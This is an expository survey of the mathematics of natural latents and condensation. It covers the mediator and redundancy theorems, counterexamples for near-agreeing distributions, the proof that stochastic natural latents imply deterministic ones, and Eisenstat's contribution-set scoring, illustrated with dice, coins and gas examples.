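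For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell use what they call the dangly bit lemma. Suppose X determines Y to within ε bits, and some Bayes net containing X holds to within ε′ bits. We can then add a copy of Y to the net, with a single arrow from X, and the new net holds to within ε + ε′ bits. The added error is the information Y gives about the rest of the net beyond what X gives. This can't be more than the uncertainty left in Y once we know X, which is at most ε.

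*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post in the same series, proves the theorem by using the lemma twice. Let m be the mediation error of Λ, and let r₁ and r₂ be the errors with which X₁ and X₂ determine Λ′. The net X₁ ← Λ → X₂ holds to within m bits. Attaching one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂ gives

Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ → Λ′

which holds to within m + r₁ + r₂ bits. Dropping X₁ and X₂ can't increase the error, and it leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, whose error is H(Λ′|Λ). If r₁ and r₂ are both at most r, then

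H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ m + 2r

If Bob's latent mediates exactly between Alice's two batches of fifty rolls, it leaves at most 0.0006 bits of uncertainty about which die she drew. With batches of ten, the bound is about 0.33 bits. With single rolls, it is 1.62 bits, which is uninformative because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty about the die to start with.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a less tidy case, in which a third agent, Carol, has a coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. Λ is the coin's bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so m = 0. The first batch determines its median, so r₁ = 0.

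The two batches usually have the same median, but not always. Summing numerically over all 1,001² possible pairs of head counts gives r₂ = 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives about 0.06 bits. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers about 6% of the possible biases, and inside it the median has roughly 1 bit of entropy.

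The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Because r₁ is zero here, we can tighten the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, because the bias predicts the first median better than a second batch of flips does.

Carol's median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. Her two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 of them. That leaves a mediation error of about 2.9 bits.

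### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

A natural latent Λ is redundant, so by the theorem every mediator determines it. Λ is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that any other mediator contains at least as much information. Λ also mediates, so it determines every redundant latent and is the largest of those. If two latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they are the same concept under different labels.

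For example, suppose that temperature is a natural latent over two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. We could learn from either chunk whether the gas is hotter than 50°C, so this fact is redundant. It contains less information than the chunks share, and we can work it out from the temperature. A complete description of every molecule in one chunk is a mediator. It contains far more information than the chunks share, and we can work out the temperature from it.

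When two latents satisfy the conditions only approximately, with mediation holding to within m bits and redundancy to within r bits, each latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about the other.

*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* describes this in terms of entropy. A latent with less entropy than the largest redundant latent, or more than the smallest mediator, can be improved on either mediation or redundancy without getting worse on the other. Between those two limits, improving one worsens the other. The closer the limits are to each other, the closer the observed variables come to having a natural latent.

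### When Alice can count on a translation

Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of X₁ and X₂. We also assume that each of their latents mediates between X₁ and X₂, as we would expect of a latent meant to explain why the two are dependent. Wentworth and Lorell show in their translatability theorem that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

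One direction follows at once. If Alice's latent is natural, every mediator determines it, and Bob's latent is a mediator.

Conversely, suppose that Alice has her guarantee. It has to cover every latent that Bob might use, including Λᴮ = X₁, which is allowed because X₁ mediates between itself and X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could instead take Λᴮ = X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. It is therefore redundant, and since we assumed that it mediates, it is natural. If the guarantee is only that Bob's latent leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's, the same two choices show that her latent is redundant to within ε bits.

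This second direction is the better reason to care about natural latents, because it shows that no weaker condition on Alice's latent is enough for translation if Bob can use any mediator, whereas many conditions might be sufficient. The argument depends heavily on Bob having that freedom, however. If Alice knew that Bob never stores raw data as his latent, she could no longer use X₁ and X₂ to show that hers must be redundant, and a weaker condition might be enough.

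The guarantee also holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the full record of the first fifty rolls, he can work out with near certainty which die Alice drew, but she can't reconstruct the rolls from the die. Translation works both ways when both latents are natural.

### Why the theory dropped noisy latents

The 2023 version was more general, at a price. It allowed latents that the observed variables don't determine, such as the exact bias of a coin, which stays slightly uncertain after any number of flips. A latent counted as redundant if X₁ and X₂ gave the same information about it:

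P(Λ|X₁, X₂) = P(Λ|X₁) = P(Λ|X₂)

For more than two observed variables, the condition was even weaker, requiring only that we could leave out any one of them without losing information about Λ. A bit that appears in just two variables out of a hundred meets this condition, but it fails the 2025 condition, which requires every variable to determine the latent on its own.

Noisy latents raise a problem that the 2025 version avoids. Alice's and Bob's models each relate their own latent to the observed variables, but neither specifies how the two latents relate to each other. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two unrelated coin flips. Bob's latent is a third flip, and Alice's latent records whether that third flip matches X₁. Bob's latent mediates because X₁ and X₂ are already independent. Alice's latent is redundant in the 2023 sense because X₁ and X₂ give the same information about it, namely none. Yet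 someone who knows both latents can work out X₁, which neither latent reveals alone. Bob's latent therefore doesn't capture all the information that Alice's latent can provide about the observed variables, so the theorem fails.

Wentworth and Lorell ruled out such cases by assuming that the two latents are independent given the observed variables. They noted in the March 2025 version that Alice can always make this true by discarding the value of her latent and drawing a new one from P(Λᴬ|X₁, X₂), using randomness independent of Bob. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the observed variables as the old one.

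Even with that assumption, the guarantee was weaker. Bob could reproduce Alice's latent only up to added noise, and two natural latents didn't have to determine each other. For example, one might be a coin's bias, and the other the same bias plus the rainfall in Honolulu on a given day. Both carry the same information about the coin, but the first doesn't determine the second. The error bound was also looser, at twice the sum of all the errors, including the mediation error and any failure of independence between the latents.

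The proof was also longer, and used rules for combining Bayes nets that Wentworth and Lorell had published in November 2023 as *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. One of these, the Frankenstein rule, applies to two nets that both hold for the same variables. If we can list the variables in an order that fits the arrows of both nets, we can build a third net by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either one. The new net's error is at most the sum of the errors of the original two.

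None of this is necessary if each observed variable determines the latent, because there is then no spare noise to link Alice's latent to Bob's or make two natural latents differ. In a note that accompanied the September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell called their earlier paper "mediocre", mainly because of its noisy latents. They had kept noisy latents for generality, and dropped them once they thought they had proved that a determined natural latent exists whenever a noisy one does.

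The exact case is easy because P(Λ|X₁) always equals P(Λ|X₂), so we can treat the distribution itself as a new latent, which each observed variable determines. Their proof for the approximate case had a fatal flaw, and a new proof did not follow until about a year later. The mediator and translatability theorems don't depend on this result, but it affects how many real situations they cover.

### Dice, gases and slow variables

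The choice of observed variables affects both the form of redundancy that holds and the error bound. Suppose we roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat each roll as a separate variable. The rolls are independent given the bias, but a single roll gives very little information about it, so only the weak form of redundancy holds, meaning any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. The error bound is also poor, because it grows with the number of variables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one variable and the other 500 as a second. They expect much better bounds from this grouping, since there are only two variables and each half gives a good estimate of the bias on its own.

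The latent has to be the bias to a reasonable precision, not the exact tally of results. If we know the tally for all 1,000 rolls and see 999 of them, we can work out the last one, so the rolls are not independent given the tally. The tally isn't redundant either, because 999 rolls don't determine it. Its last digits depend on details of individual rolls, which a natural latent has to leave out.

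The approximation is also rougher than it may sound. If a coin can have any bias, a second batch of flips as long as the first halves the variance of our estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the batches are. One batch therefore always lacks about half a bit that the other would supply. For a six-sided die, which has five free probabilities, it lacks about two and a half bits. As the batches get longer, the missing information becomes a smaller fraction of the information they share. Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, and longer ones would share more. Alice's case is much easier because her bag holds only two dice, with no possibilities in between, so the error shrinks to almost nothing.

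Temperature does better than a die because even a small chunk of gas contains so many molecules. A chunk with 10²⁰ molecules determines the temperature to roughly one part in 10¹⁰, which is about 33 bits of information, so half a bit is small by comparison. All the chunks in a container give almost exactly the same estimate, so temperature is close to redundant. It is also close to a mediator, because chaotic collisions make the detailed states of the chunks approximately independent given the temperature, as long as the chunks aren't too near each other. If we are also unsure of the pressure, the natural latent is the temperature and pressure together.

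Wentworth and Lorell present the gas as an intuitive example and don't calculate its errors. Temperature mediates between distant chunks of gas for people, and for any machine that can't keep track of every molecule, but this can fail for an observer with unlimited computing power. If one side of the room started out warmer than the other, the gas evolved from a much smaller set of possible states than its final temperature would suggest. Such an observer could trace the collisions backwards and find that distant chunks have more in common than their temperature.

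Their last example is a Markov chain in which one part of the state changes much more slowly than the rest. Consider the two-bit message from the Telephone Theorem again. The second bit still flips with probability 0.1 at each step, but the first bit, which was previously copied perfectly, now flips with a probability of one in a million.

Let X₁ be the original message, X₂ the message after twenty steps, and Λ the original value of the slow bit. The original message determines Λ exactly, and the later message determines it to within about 0.0003 bits. Given Λ, the two messages share only about 0.0001 bits, which is all that remains of the fast bit. The slow bit is therefore a natural latent to a very good approximation.

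The choice of twenty steps matters. After a single step, the fast bit still carries 0.53 bits, so the slow bit alone doesn't mediate. After a million steps, the slow bit matches its original value only about 57% of the time, so it is no longer redundant. For the slow bit to be a natural latent, there has to be a range of times long enough for the fast part of the state to lose the information about where it started and short enough for the slow part to stay as it was. Natural latents can describe what survives in that range, whereas the Telephone Theorem covers only the limit, where even the slow bit is lost.

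### Will learners use these latents?

The theorems prove that a translation exists, but they don't provide it and, like Wentworth's earlier definitions, they don't limit how hard it is to compute. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those latents. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* describes such a latent as a natural Schelling point, a choice that two agents can both settle on without discussing it. The agents would still have to work out which word refers to which latent over which part of the world. They would also have to agree on their predictions, and even a small disagreement can sometimes undermine the guarantee.

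The same reasoning applies to scientific theories. Suppose a physicist's concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts, and whose latents explain all the interactions between them, must contain enough information to recover the old concept. The physicist could in principle check this without knowing the later theory. Wentworth and Lorell have in mind the way general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit.

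Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments that different learners will come to use natural latents, though they acknowledge that this wasn't their paper's main question.

The first starts from the fact that a natural latent is the smallest mediator. A learner that has to predict some observed variables from others with limited memory should therefore tend to keep the natural latent and drop the rest. In Alice's dice example, someone who has seen fifty rolls can predict the next fifty almost as well from a single bit recording whether most of the rolls were high as from all fifty results, because that bit nearly always identifies the die.

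The other argument is that a learner whose conclusions mustn't depend on any one input should rely on information it could also get from its other inputs. A natural latent contains all such information because it is the largest redundant latent.

Both arguments are plausible, but each adds an assumption about the learner that isn't in the theorems. A learner with plenty of memory doesn't need to compress. If Bob stores all fifty rolls, he meets every condition of the translatability theorem, and the die's identity is very nearly a function of what he stores. Yet his model need not contain a separate part that represents the die, so a researcher could calculate the die's identity from the stored rolls without finding it as a unit that Bob uses.

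It's also doubtful that natural latents match the concepts people have words for. Suppose the observed variables are individual people, and we hope the latent over them will be the concept "human". Mediation requires the latent to account for everything that any two people have in common beyond chance. Some of these similarities are found only within a group, such as children, members of one family or speakers of one language. To make all these people independent, the latent would have to contain facts about every such group, which is far more than anyone means by "human". The strong form of redundancy would also require those facts to be recoverable from each person alone, which they aren't. A single latent over everybody is therefore unsuited to finding such concepts. Eisenstat's condensation instead uses many latents, each for its own group of observed variables.

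## 2024–2025: where natural latents break down, and what was repaired

An exact natural latent can exist only if the observed variables are independent given a deterministic constraint between them, and Wentworth and Lorell show that this condition is also sufficient. A table can illustrate this for two variables, with a row for each value of X₁, a column for each value of X₂, and the probability of each pair in its cell. An exact natural latent exists when we can reorder the rows and columns so that all the probability falls into blocks that share no rows or columns, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The latent is the block's label, which we can work out from either variable alone.

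Every cell outside the blocks must have probability exactly zero. If every pair of values is possible, as with two batches of Alice's rolls, the whole table is one block, so any interesting natural latent has to be approximate.

### Two bits that agree 90% of the time

Sometimes not even a good approximation to a natural latent exists. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that agree 90% of the time. Learning one leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other, so they share 0.531 bits. A constant latent is perfectly redundant, but it explains none of the shared information, so its mediation error is 0.531 bits. If we use X₁ as the latent, mediation holds exactly, but X₂ leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it.

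Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that a constant or a copy of one variable can serve as a latent for any pair of variables. There is therefore always a latent with an error no larger than the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). Variables that are nearly independent or nearly identical always have a good natural latent, though not always an interesting one. The difficult cases are in between. For fair bits, this bound is largest when they agree about 89% of the time, where the constant and the copy each have an error of half a bit.

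Spreading the error more evenly doesn't reduce the total. For a latent that equals 1 only when both bits are 1, each bit leaves 0.235 bits of uncertainty about the latent, and the mediation error is 0.007 bits, for a total of 0.476 bits. Any non-constant function of the two bits has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits, so copying one bit is the best choice.

The example also shows that the error bound in the main theorem can't be improved in general. The constant mediates to within 0.531 bits, and the copy of X₁ is redundant with errors of 0 and 0.469. The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty the constant leaves about X₁ to 0.531 + 0.469 = 1 bit, and the constant leaves exactly 1 bit. In this example, two learners could choose latents of nearly equal quality that share no information.

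### Almost the same predictions

Even where good natural latents exist, the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on the distribution of the observed variables. Alice's latent is redundant under her distribution, and Bob's latent mediates under his. The proof attaches copies of her latent to X₁ and X₂ in his Bayes net, which makes sense only if X₁ and X₂ have the same distribution in both models.

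Real learners never agree exactly, so one would hope that nearly equal distributions have nearly equivalent natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell showed in June 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, that this is false if "nearly equal" means a small KL divergence. In their counterexample, someone sends a random message X₁ of a million bits down a line, and X₂ is what comes out. If the line works, X₂ equals X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a million random bits unrelated to X₁. Alice gives a broken line a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob gives a working line the same tiny probability:

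P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P_working + 2⁻⁵⁰ P_broken

Q = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P_broken + 2⁻⁵⁰ P_working

P is Alice's distribution and Q is Bob's. Almost every outcome Alice expects is about 2⁵⁰ times less likely under Q, so D(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits for the same reason. Both are small compared with the two million bits they are predicting.

Alice can use the message X₁ as her latent. It mediates exactly, and X₂ determines it unless the line is broken, which adds an error of about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, which is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are natural to an excellent approximation, yet Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

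More extreme values make the mismatch worse. With a mixing probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and messages of 2⁵⁰ bits, the divergences are about 100 bits and the latents' errors about 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, but the latents differ by about 10¹⁵ bits. This rules out any bound that depends only on the divergences and the errors and shrinks as such a bound should.

It's debatable whether Alice and Bob nearly agree in any ordinary sense. Seeing a single pair of messages would almost certainly show which of them was right, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two distributions are intuitively very different. But they were reluctant to give up KL divergence because it fits the rest of information theory and they hoped to connect natural latents to thermodynamics.

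Some readers doubted that robustness was desirable. One compared the counterexample to a neuroscience paper whose short, decisive experiment settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. The paper contains few bits compared with a brain, but its readers may rightly reorganise all their concepts. If so, the counterexample describes how learning works, and the theory should allow for concepts that sometimes change abruptly. This view of learning is reasonable, but it limits what the theorem can guarantee. Two learners whose evidence differs by 50 bits may have no translation between their concepts, and the theorem offers no way to tell when this will happen.

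Another reader asked whether a realistic agent would use either latent. People with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a set of concepts for each and a probability for which hypothesis is right. A similar approach works here, using the latent "the message, if X₁ and X₂ match, and otherwise nothing". Either variable alone determines this latent except for whether the line works, and Alice and Bob are each almost certain about that. The latent is therefore natural to within a tiny fraction of a bit under both distributions. Alice's and Bob's original latents each approximate it well under their own distribution, but not under the other's.

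Along these lines, Wentworth and Lorell suggested requiring latents built by resampling, which means drawing a fresh value of each observed variable given all the others and using the fresh values as the latent. In the example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they usually contain. But they now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, about what a given value of the latent implies for X₁ and X₂. A month later, Wentworth and Lorell added a bound for the general case, which they called mediocre because it grows with the number of observed variables.

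### Agreeing on data instead of probabilities

Another way around the problem is to do without a shared distribution. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised learner that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), a customer who is a Solomonoff inductor orders an unfamiliar drink by pointing at someone else's glass. The bartender, also a Solomonoff inductor, brings what the customer expected. For this to work, the two must roughly agree on what counts as that kind of drink, and the puzzle is to explain that agreement.

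In algorithmic information theory, the length of the shortest program that prints a string x, written K(x), replaces entropy. K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it has x as input. The observed variables become two particular strings, x₁ and x₂, and a latent is a string too. The two conditions have direct counterparts. A string Λ mediates if, with Λ as input, printing x₁ and x₂ together takes about as long a program as printing each separately. A string Λ′ is redundant if one short program computes it from x₁ and another computes it from x₂. The main theorem also has a counterpart:

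K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ m + r₁ + r₂

where m is the number of bits saved by printing the two strings together, r₁ and r₂ are the lengths of the programs that compute Λ′, and the inequality ignores terms that grow only with the logarithm of the strings' lengths.

No probabilities appear in this inequality, so Alice and Bob don't have to agree on any. If they use different programming languages, translating between them adds only a fixed number of bits, the length of a compiler. If the line works and they both see two matching messages, the message is a natural latent for both of them. Bob was nearly sure that the line was broken, so his best code for the pair is about 50 bits longer than Alice's, but this adds only about 50 bits to an error that we compare with a million bits.

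Wentworth claims only that this version partly avoids the problem. One reader objected that it requires Alice and Bob to have observed the same data. The customer and the bartender see the glass from different angles, so they don't receive the same strings, and they would first have to work out what in the room they are both looking at. K also can't be computed in general, so this version doesn't provide the translation either.

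### From noisy latents to determined ones

The other main repair concerned noisy latents, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic. They call latents that the observed variables determine deterministic. For two observed variables, a stochastic natural latent makes three quantities small:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ), I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁)

A deterministic one makes I(X₁;X₂|Λ), H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) small, which is harder.

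For example, suppose that on cold mornings your bathroom mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples, both below nearly the same temperature. Once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, and vice versa. Temperature is therefore approximately a stochastic natural latent over mirror and skin. It isn't a deterministic one, because you can't tell 5°C from 8°C by looking at a foggy mirror. But whether the temperature is below the threshold is a deterministic natural latent, and it explains the connection between mirror and skin just as well.

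Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is a good stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* gave the basic intuition for one case. If we write the latent as a string of bits, the later bits may be mostly noise, so we can keep only the first without losing much.

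The change increases the total error for the two bits that agree 90% of the time. Suppose that each is a copy of a hidden fair bit, with an independent 5.3% chance of error. The hidden bit mediates exactly, and its two stochastic redundancy errors are 0.171 bits each, for a total of 0.342. The lowest total for any function of the two observed bits is 0.469, about 1.4 times as much. The conjecture was that some fixed constant bounds this ratio for every distribution.

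### The resampling error

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof with a multiple of nine. It relied on a claim that they published a day earlier, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Start with a stochastic natural latent Λ and replace it with a new latent Λ′, drawn at random using only the value of X₂:

P(X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂, Λ′ = λ) = P(X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂) P(Λ = λ|X₂ = x₂)

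Once we know X₂, X₁ gives no further information about Λ′, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The claim was that the other condition still holds approximately. This seems plausible because if X₁ and X₂ contained nearly the same information about Λ, redrawing Λ from X₂ shouldn't change much.

The main proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, then considered resampled latents for which no error could be reduced without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell argued that if two values of such a latent are compatible with the same observations, we can merge them without increasing any error. After all such merges, the observed variables determine the latent.

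Jeremy Gillen had commented early on that the key technique felt like magic and made him suspicious. In October, he and Harwood found numerical counterexamples to the resampling claim, involving outcomes with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹¹. Wentworth and Lorell could make the bound fail more and more severely by adjusting the numbers. At one point they thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory.

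KL divergence is very sensitive to rare outcomes, because it includes the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which has no upper limit. Lorell (2025) therefore switched to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M is always at least half of P and half of Q, so this can't exceed 1 bit. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so we can bound the combined effect of several small changes by adding up their individual effects, which KL divergence doesn't allow. Lorell proved that resampling does approximately conserve both redundancy and mediation by this measure. But the rest of the theory measures errors by KL divergence, so the theorem about deterministic latents was still missing.

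The resampling claim was false, but Gillen and Harwood's other experiments suggested that the theorem it was meant to support was still true. For several families of distributions, they searched numerically for the best deterministic and stochastic latents. By Harwood's account, the best deterministic latent never had more than about twice the total error of the best stochastic one. The deterministic latents they found were usually a copy or a constant.

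Another approach starts from the sum of a latent's information about each observed variable, I(X₁;Λ) + I(X₂;Λ). *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that, among deterministic latents with a given entropy, the one with the highest sum has both the lowest mediation error and the lowest combined redundancy error. A deterministic latent that matched a stochastic one in its information about X₁, about X₂ and about the pair would have the same mediation error, and each of its redundancy errors would be at most twice the original bound. But such a latent may not exist. In the two-bit example, the hidden bit carries 0.873 bits of information about the pair, and no function of the pair has that entropy.

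### The final theorem

Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, published a proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. For any two observed variables with finitely many possible values, and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic latent Λ′ such that

I(X₁;X₂|Λ′) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ C [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)]

where C is the same number for every distribution. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Readers, also working with language models, soon reported reducing it to 698 and then to 96. They also reported that C can't be lower than 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to be between about 2 and 5. One reader extended the theorem to any number of observed variables, with a constant that depends on how many there are, for both the strong and weak forms of redundancy.

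The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a small, trusted program checks every step. The proof is so unwieldy that Lorell didn't write it out in prose and hadn't studied it closely himself. We can trust the result without following the proof, but someone has to check that the statement in Lean is the intended one. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean confirmed that Lorell's proof also established the reader's version. This is good evidence that the theorem is true, but it gives little insight into why.

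The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. A natural way to strengthen it is to also require that the deterministic latent mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, but this fails. A reader posted a counterexample, produced by the language model Claude Opus 5, that uses two noisy bits like those above. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability 0.001 and otherwise reveals nothing. Its mediation error is very slightly below 0.531 bits, so the deterministic latent can't be constant, and its total redundancy error is about 0.0005 bits. Every non-constant function of the bits has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a thousand times as much. We can make this ratio as large as we like by revealing X₁ even less often.

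A finite constant settles the conjecture, but a large one can make the bound useless in practice. For the two bits, C = 96 gives a bound of about 33 bits, even though the two bits together contain less than 2 bits of information.

The theorem does better on data with a clear natural latent, and it makes such latents easier to look for. The three stochastic conditions are symmetrical because each of X₁, X₂ and Λ must mediate between the other two. A researcher can therefore search a dataset for three measured variables that meet these conditions and use one as the latent, without having to invent a hidden variable and fit it to the data. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent over the other two.

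Suppose Alice rolls her die 150 times and gives a researcher the results in three batches of fifty, without mentioning the bag. Any one batch identifies the die to within 0.0003 bits, so given one batch, the other two share at most 0.0003 bits. The three errors add up to at most 0.0009 bits. With C = 96, there must be a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.1 bits, which is a useful guarantee because the batches share about 1 bit. With C = 1771, the bound would be 1.6 bits, more than the batches share. The theorem doesn't identify the latent, and Lorell would like a proof that constructs it. In this case, it's easy to guess that the latent is whether most of the rolls in a batch were high.

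### Who chooses the observed variables?

All these results except the search through a dataset start with X₁ and X₂ already chosen. Wentworth and Lorell call it a crucial assumption that both agents can agree on a way to divide what they observe. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't require this.

Suppose Alice and Bob both model four readings, a, s, s and b, where a, s and b are independent fair coin flips. Alice divides the readings into the left pair and the right pair. Her two variables share s, which is an exact natural latent. Bob divides the same readings into the inner pair and the outer pair. His two variables are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent. Alice and Bob agree about the probability of every set of readings, but Bob's latent contains no information about Alice's. The theorem doesn't apply because Bob's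 latent mediates between his pairs but not between hers.

If the readings came from four places in a row, Wentworth's argument that physical influence is local would count against Bob's division, because his outer pair combines the readings from the two ends. The assumption also requires only that Alice and Bob have one division in common, which needn't include everything they observe.

They could also search for divisions instead of assuming one. In a discussion of such work, Daniel C describes taking a set of variables and looking for subsets, possibly overlapping, that have a nontrivial natural latent between them. If Bob did this with the four readings, he would find that s is a natural latent between the second and the third.

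Exhaustive searches quickly become impractical, however. With twenty readings, there are about 1.7 billion ways to pick two separate groups. A search may also find far too many latents. One critic expects real agents to have latents at every scale, most of them too obscure to matter for communication, and sees nothing in the theory that picks out the important ones. Some latents are natural over much larger regions of space and time than others, so the size of the region could help identify the important ones, although a small region can matter a great deal to the people in it.

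Also, searching only regroups the variables the agents start with. It doesn't help if Bob's basic variables are mixtures of Alice's, such as the centre of mass and displacement of two particles, so the agents still need to start from the same list of variables.

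## 2025: condensation

Eisenstat's theory of condensation also starts from an agreed list of observed variables, but nobody has to sort them into two groups first. In the earlier example, Alice divided the four readings a, s, s and b into left and right pairs, while Bob divided them into inner and outer pairs. In condensation, each reading can be a separate observed variable. We then look for a family of latents, each labelled with the readings it helps to determine. The best family here is a for the first reading, s for the two in the middle and b for the last, so we find the grouping through the analysis instead of assuming it.

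### Reading as little as possible

Shannon's theory concerns the shortest way to record everything. As Demski points out in *Condensation*, the codes that come closest to Shannon's limit jumble the data so much that we usually have to decompress a whole file before we can do anything with it. A bird-watcher with a perfectly compressed diary would have to decode all of it to find out what visited the feeder last Tuesday. Algorithmic information theory has the same weakness. The shortest program for printing some data may be incomprehensible, because it is chosen only for its length, though people like to imagine that it resembles a scientific theory of the data.

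Eisenstat instead minimises how much we have to read to answer questions about the data. Demski pictures an information desk whose clerks rely entirely on a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. A guest asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The only quantity to minimise is the amount of text the clerk fetches.

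Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics, another is about population dynamics, and both answers use differential equations. We could explain the equations in both notebooks, or once in a third notebook that has both tags. For a guest with only one of the questions, the clerk fetches the same amount of text either way, but for a guest with both, the third notebook lets the clerk fetch the explanation once instead of twice. The theory therefore depends on guests who ask several questions together. If every guest asked only one, we could write a separate notebook for each question and would never need a shared concept.

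In a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls the aim "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the record is enough to answer a typical question. For example, we can tell whether a number is negative by looking for a minus sign, whereas we have to combine many cues to judge the mood of a party.

### Contribution sets and scores

In the mathematical version, the questions become variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which Eisenstat calls given variables. Demski explains that he avoided the word "observable" because dividing our observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme, and because the variables may be things nobody observes directly, such as concepts we already have.

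A latent variable model has a latent Λ(A) for every non-empty set A of observed variables. The set A is the latent's contribution set and corresponds to a notebook's tags. With three observed variables there are seven possible contribution sets, but most of the latents can be constants, which we can ignore. If we want several latents with the same contribution set, we bundle them into one. The only requirement is that each observed variable Xᵢ must be a function of the latents whose contribution sets include it, so that no information is lost.

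For example, with many flips of a coin of unknown bias, the latent that contributes to every flip would be the bias, and a latent that contributes to only one flip would record how that flip landed. A natural latent leaves out such details about individual variables, whereas condensation must include them in some latent.

*Elementary condensation* (2026), an attempt to make the theory work on a computer, gives a small example. A fair coin flip picks the topic, animals or tools. Each of three tokens (here, words) is then chosen independently, from cat and dog if the topic is animals or from hammer and saw if it is tools. There are four bits in total, one for the topic and one private bit for each token.

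We could store each token separately, using 2 bits each. To answer a question about tokens 1 and 2, we would then read 4 bits, including the topic twice, even though the two tokens contain only 3 bits of information. If we store the topic once, with all three tokens as its contribution set, and store only the private bit for each token, we read only 3 bits to answer the same question.

The topic also needs the right contribution set. If we label it as contributing only to tokens 2 and 3, we can no longer use it to rebuild token 1, so token 1's own latent has to contain the full 2 bits. Answering a question about tokens 1 and 2 then takes 4 bits again. The table adds a fourth arrangement, which stores everything in a single latent that contributes to all three tokens, like an ordinary compressed file.

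| Question about | Information in the answer | Separate tokens | Single file | Topic for tokens 2 and 3 | Topic for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one token | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| tokens 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| tokens 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| tokens 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three tokens | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A single file is ideal for a question about everything but wasteful for any other question. Separate storage is ideal for questions about single tokens, but only the arrangement that stores the topic in its proper place is ideal for every question.

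These costs are simple scores. The simple score of a set S of observed variables is the total entropy of all the latents we have to read:

simple score of S = Σ H(Λ(A)), summed over every A that overlaps S

This is stricter than it needs to be. If we read a latent to answer some question, we also read every latent whose contribution set is larger and includes the first one's, because it overlaps S as well. We can therefore use the broader latents to decode the narrower ones, as a notebook on fluid mechanics can assume that the reader has the one on differential equations. The conditioned score takes this into account:

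conditioned score of S = Σ H(Λ(A) | all Λ(B) with B strictly larger than A and containing it), over the same sets A

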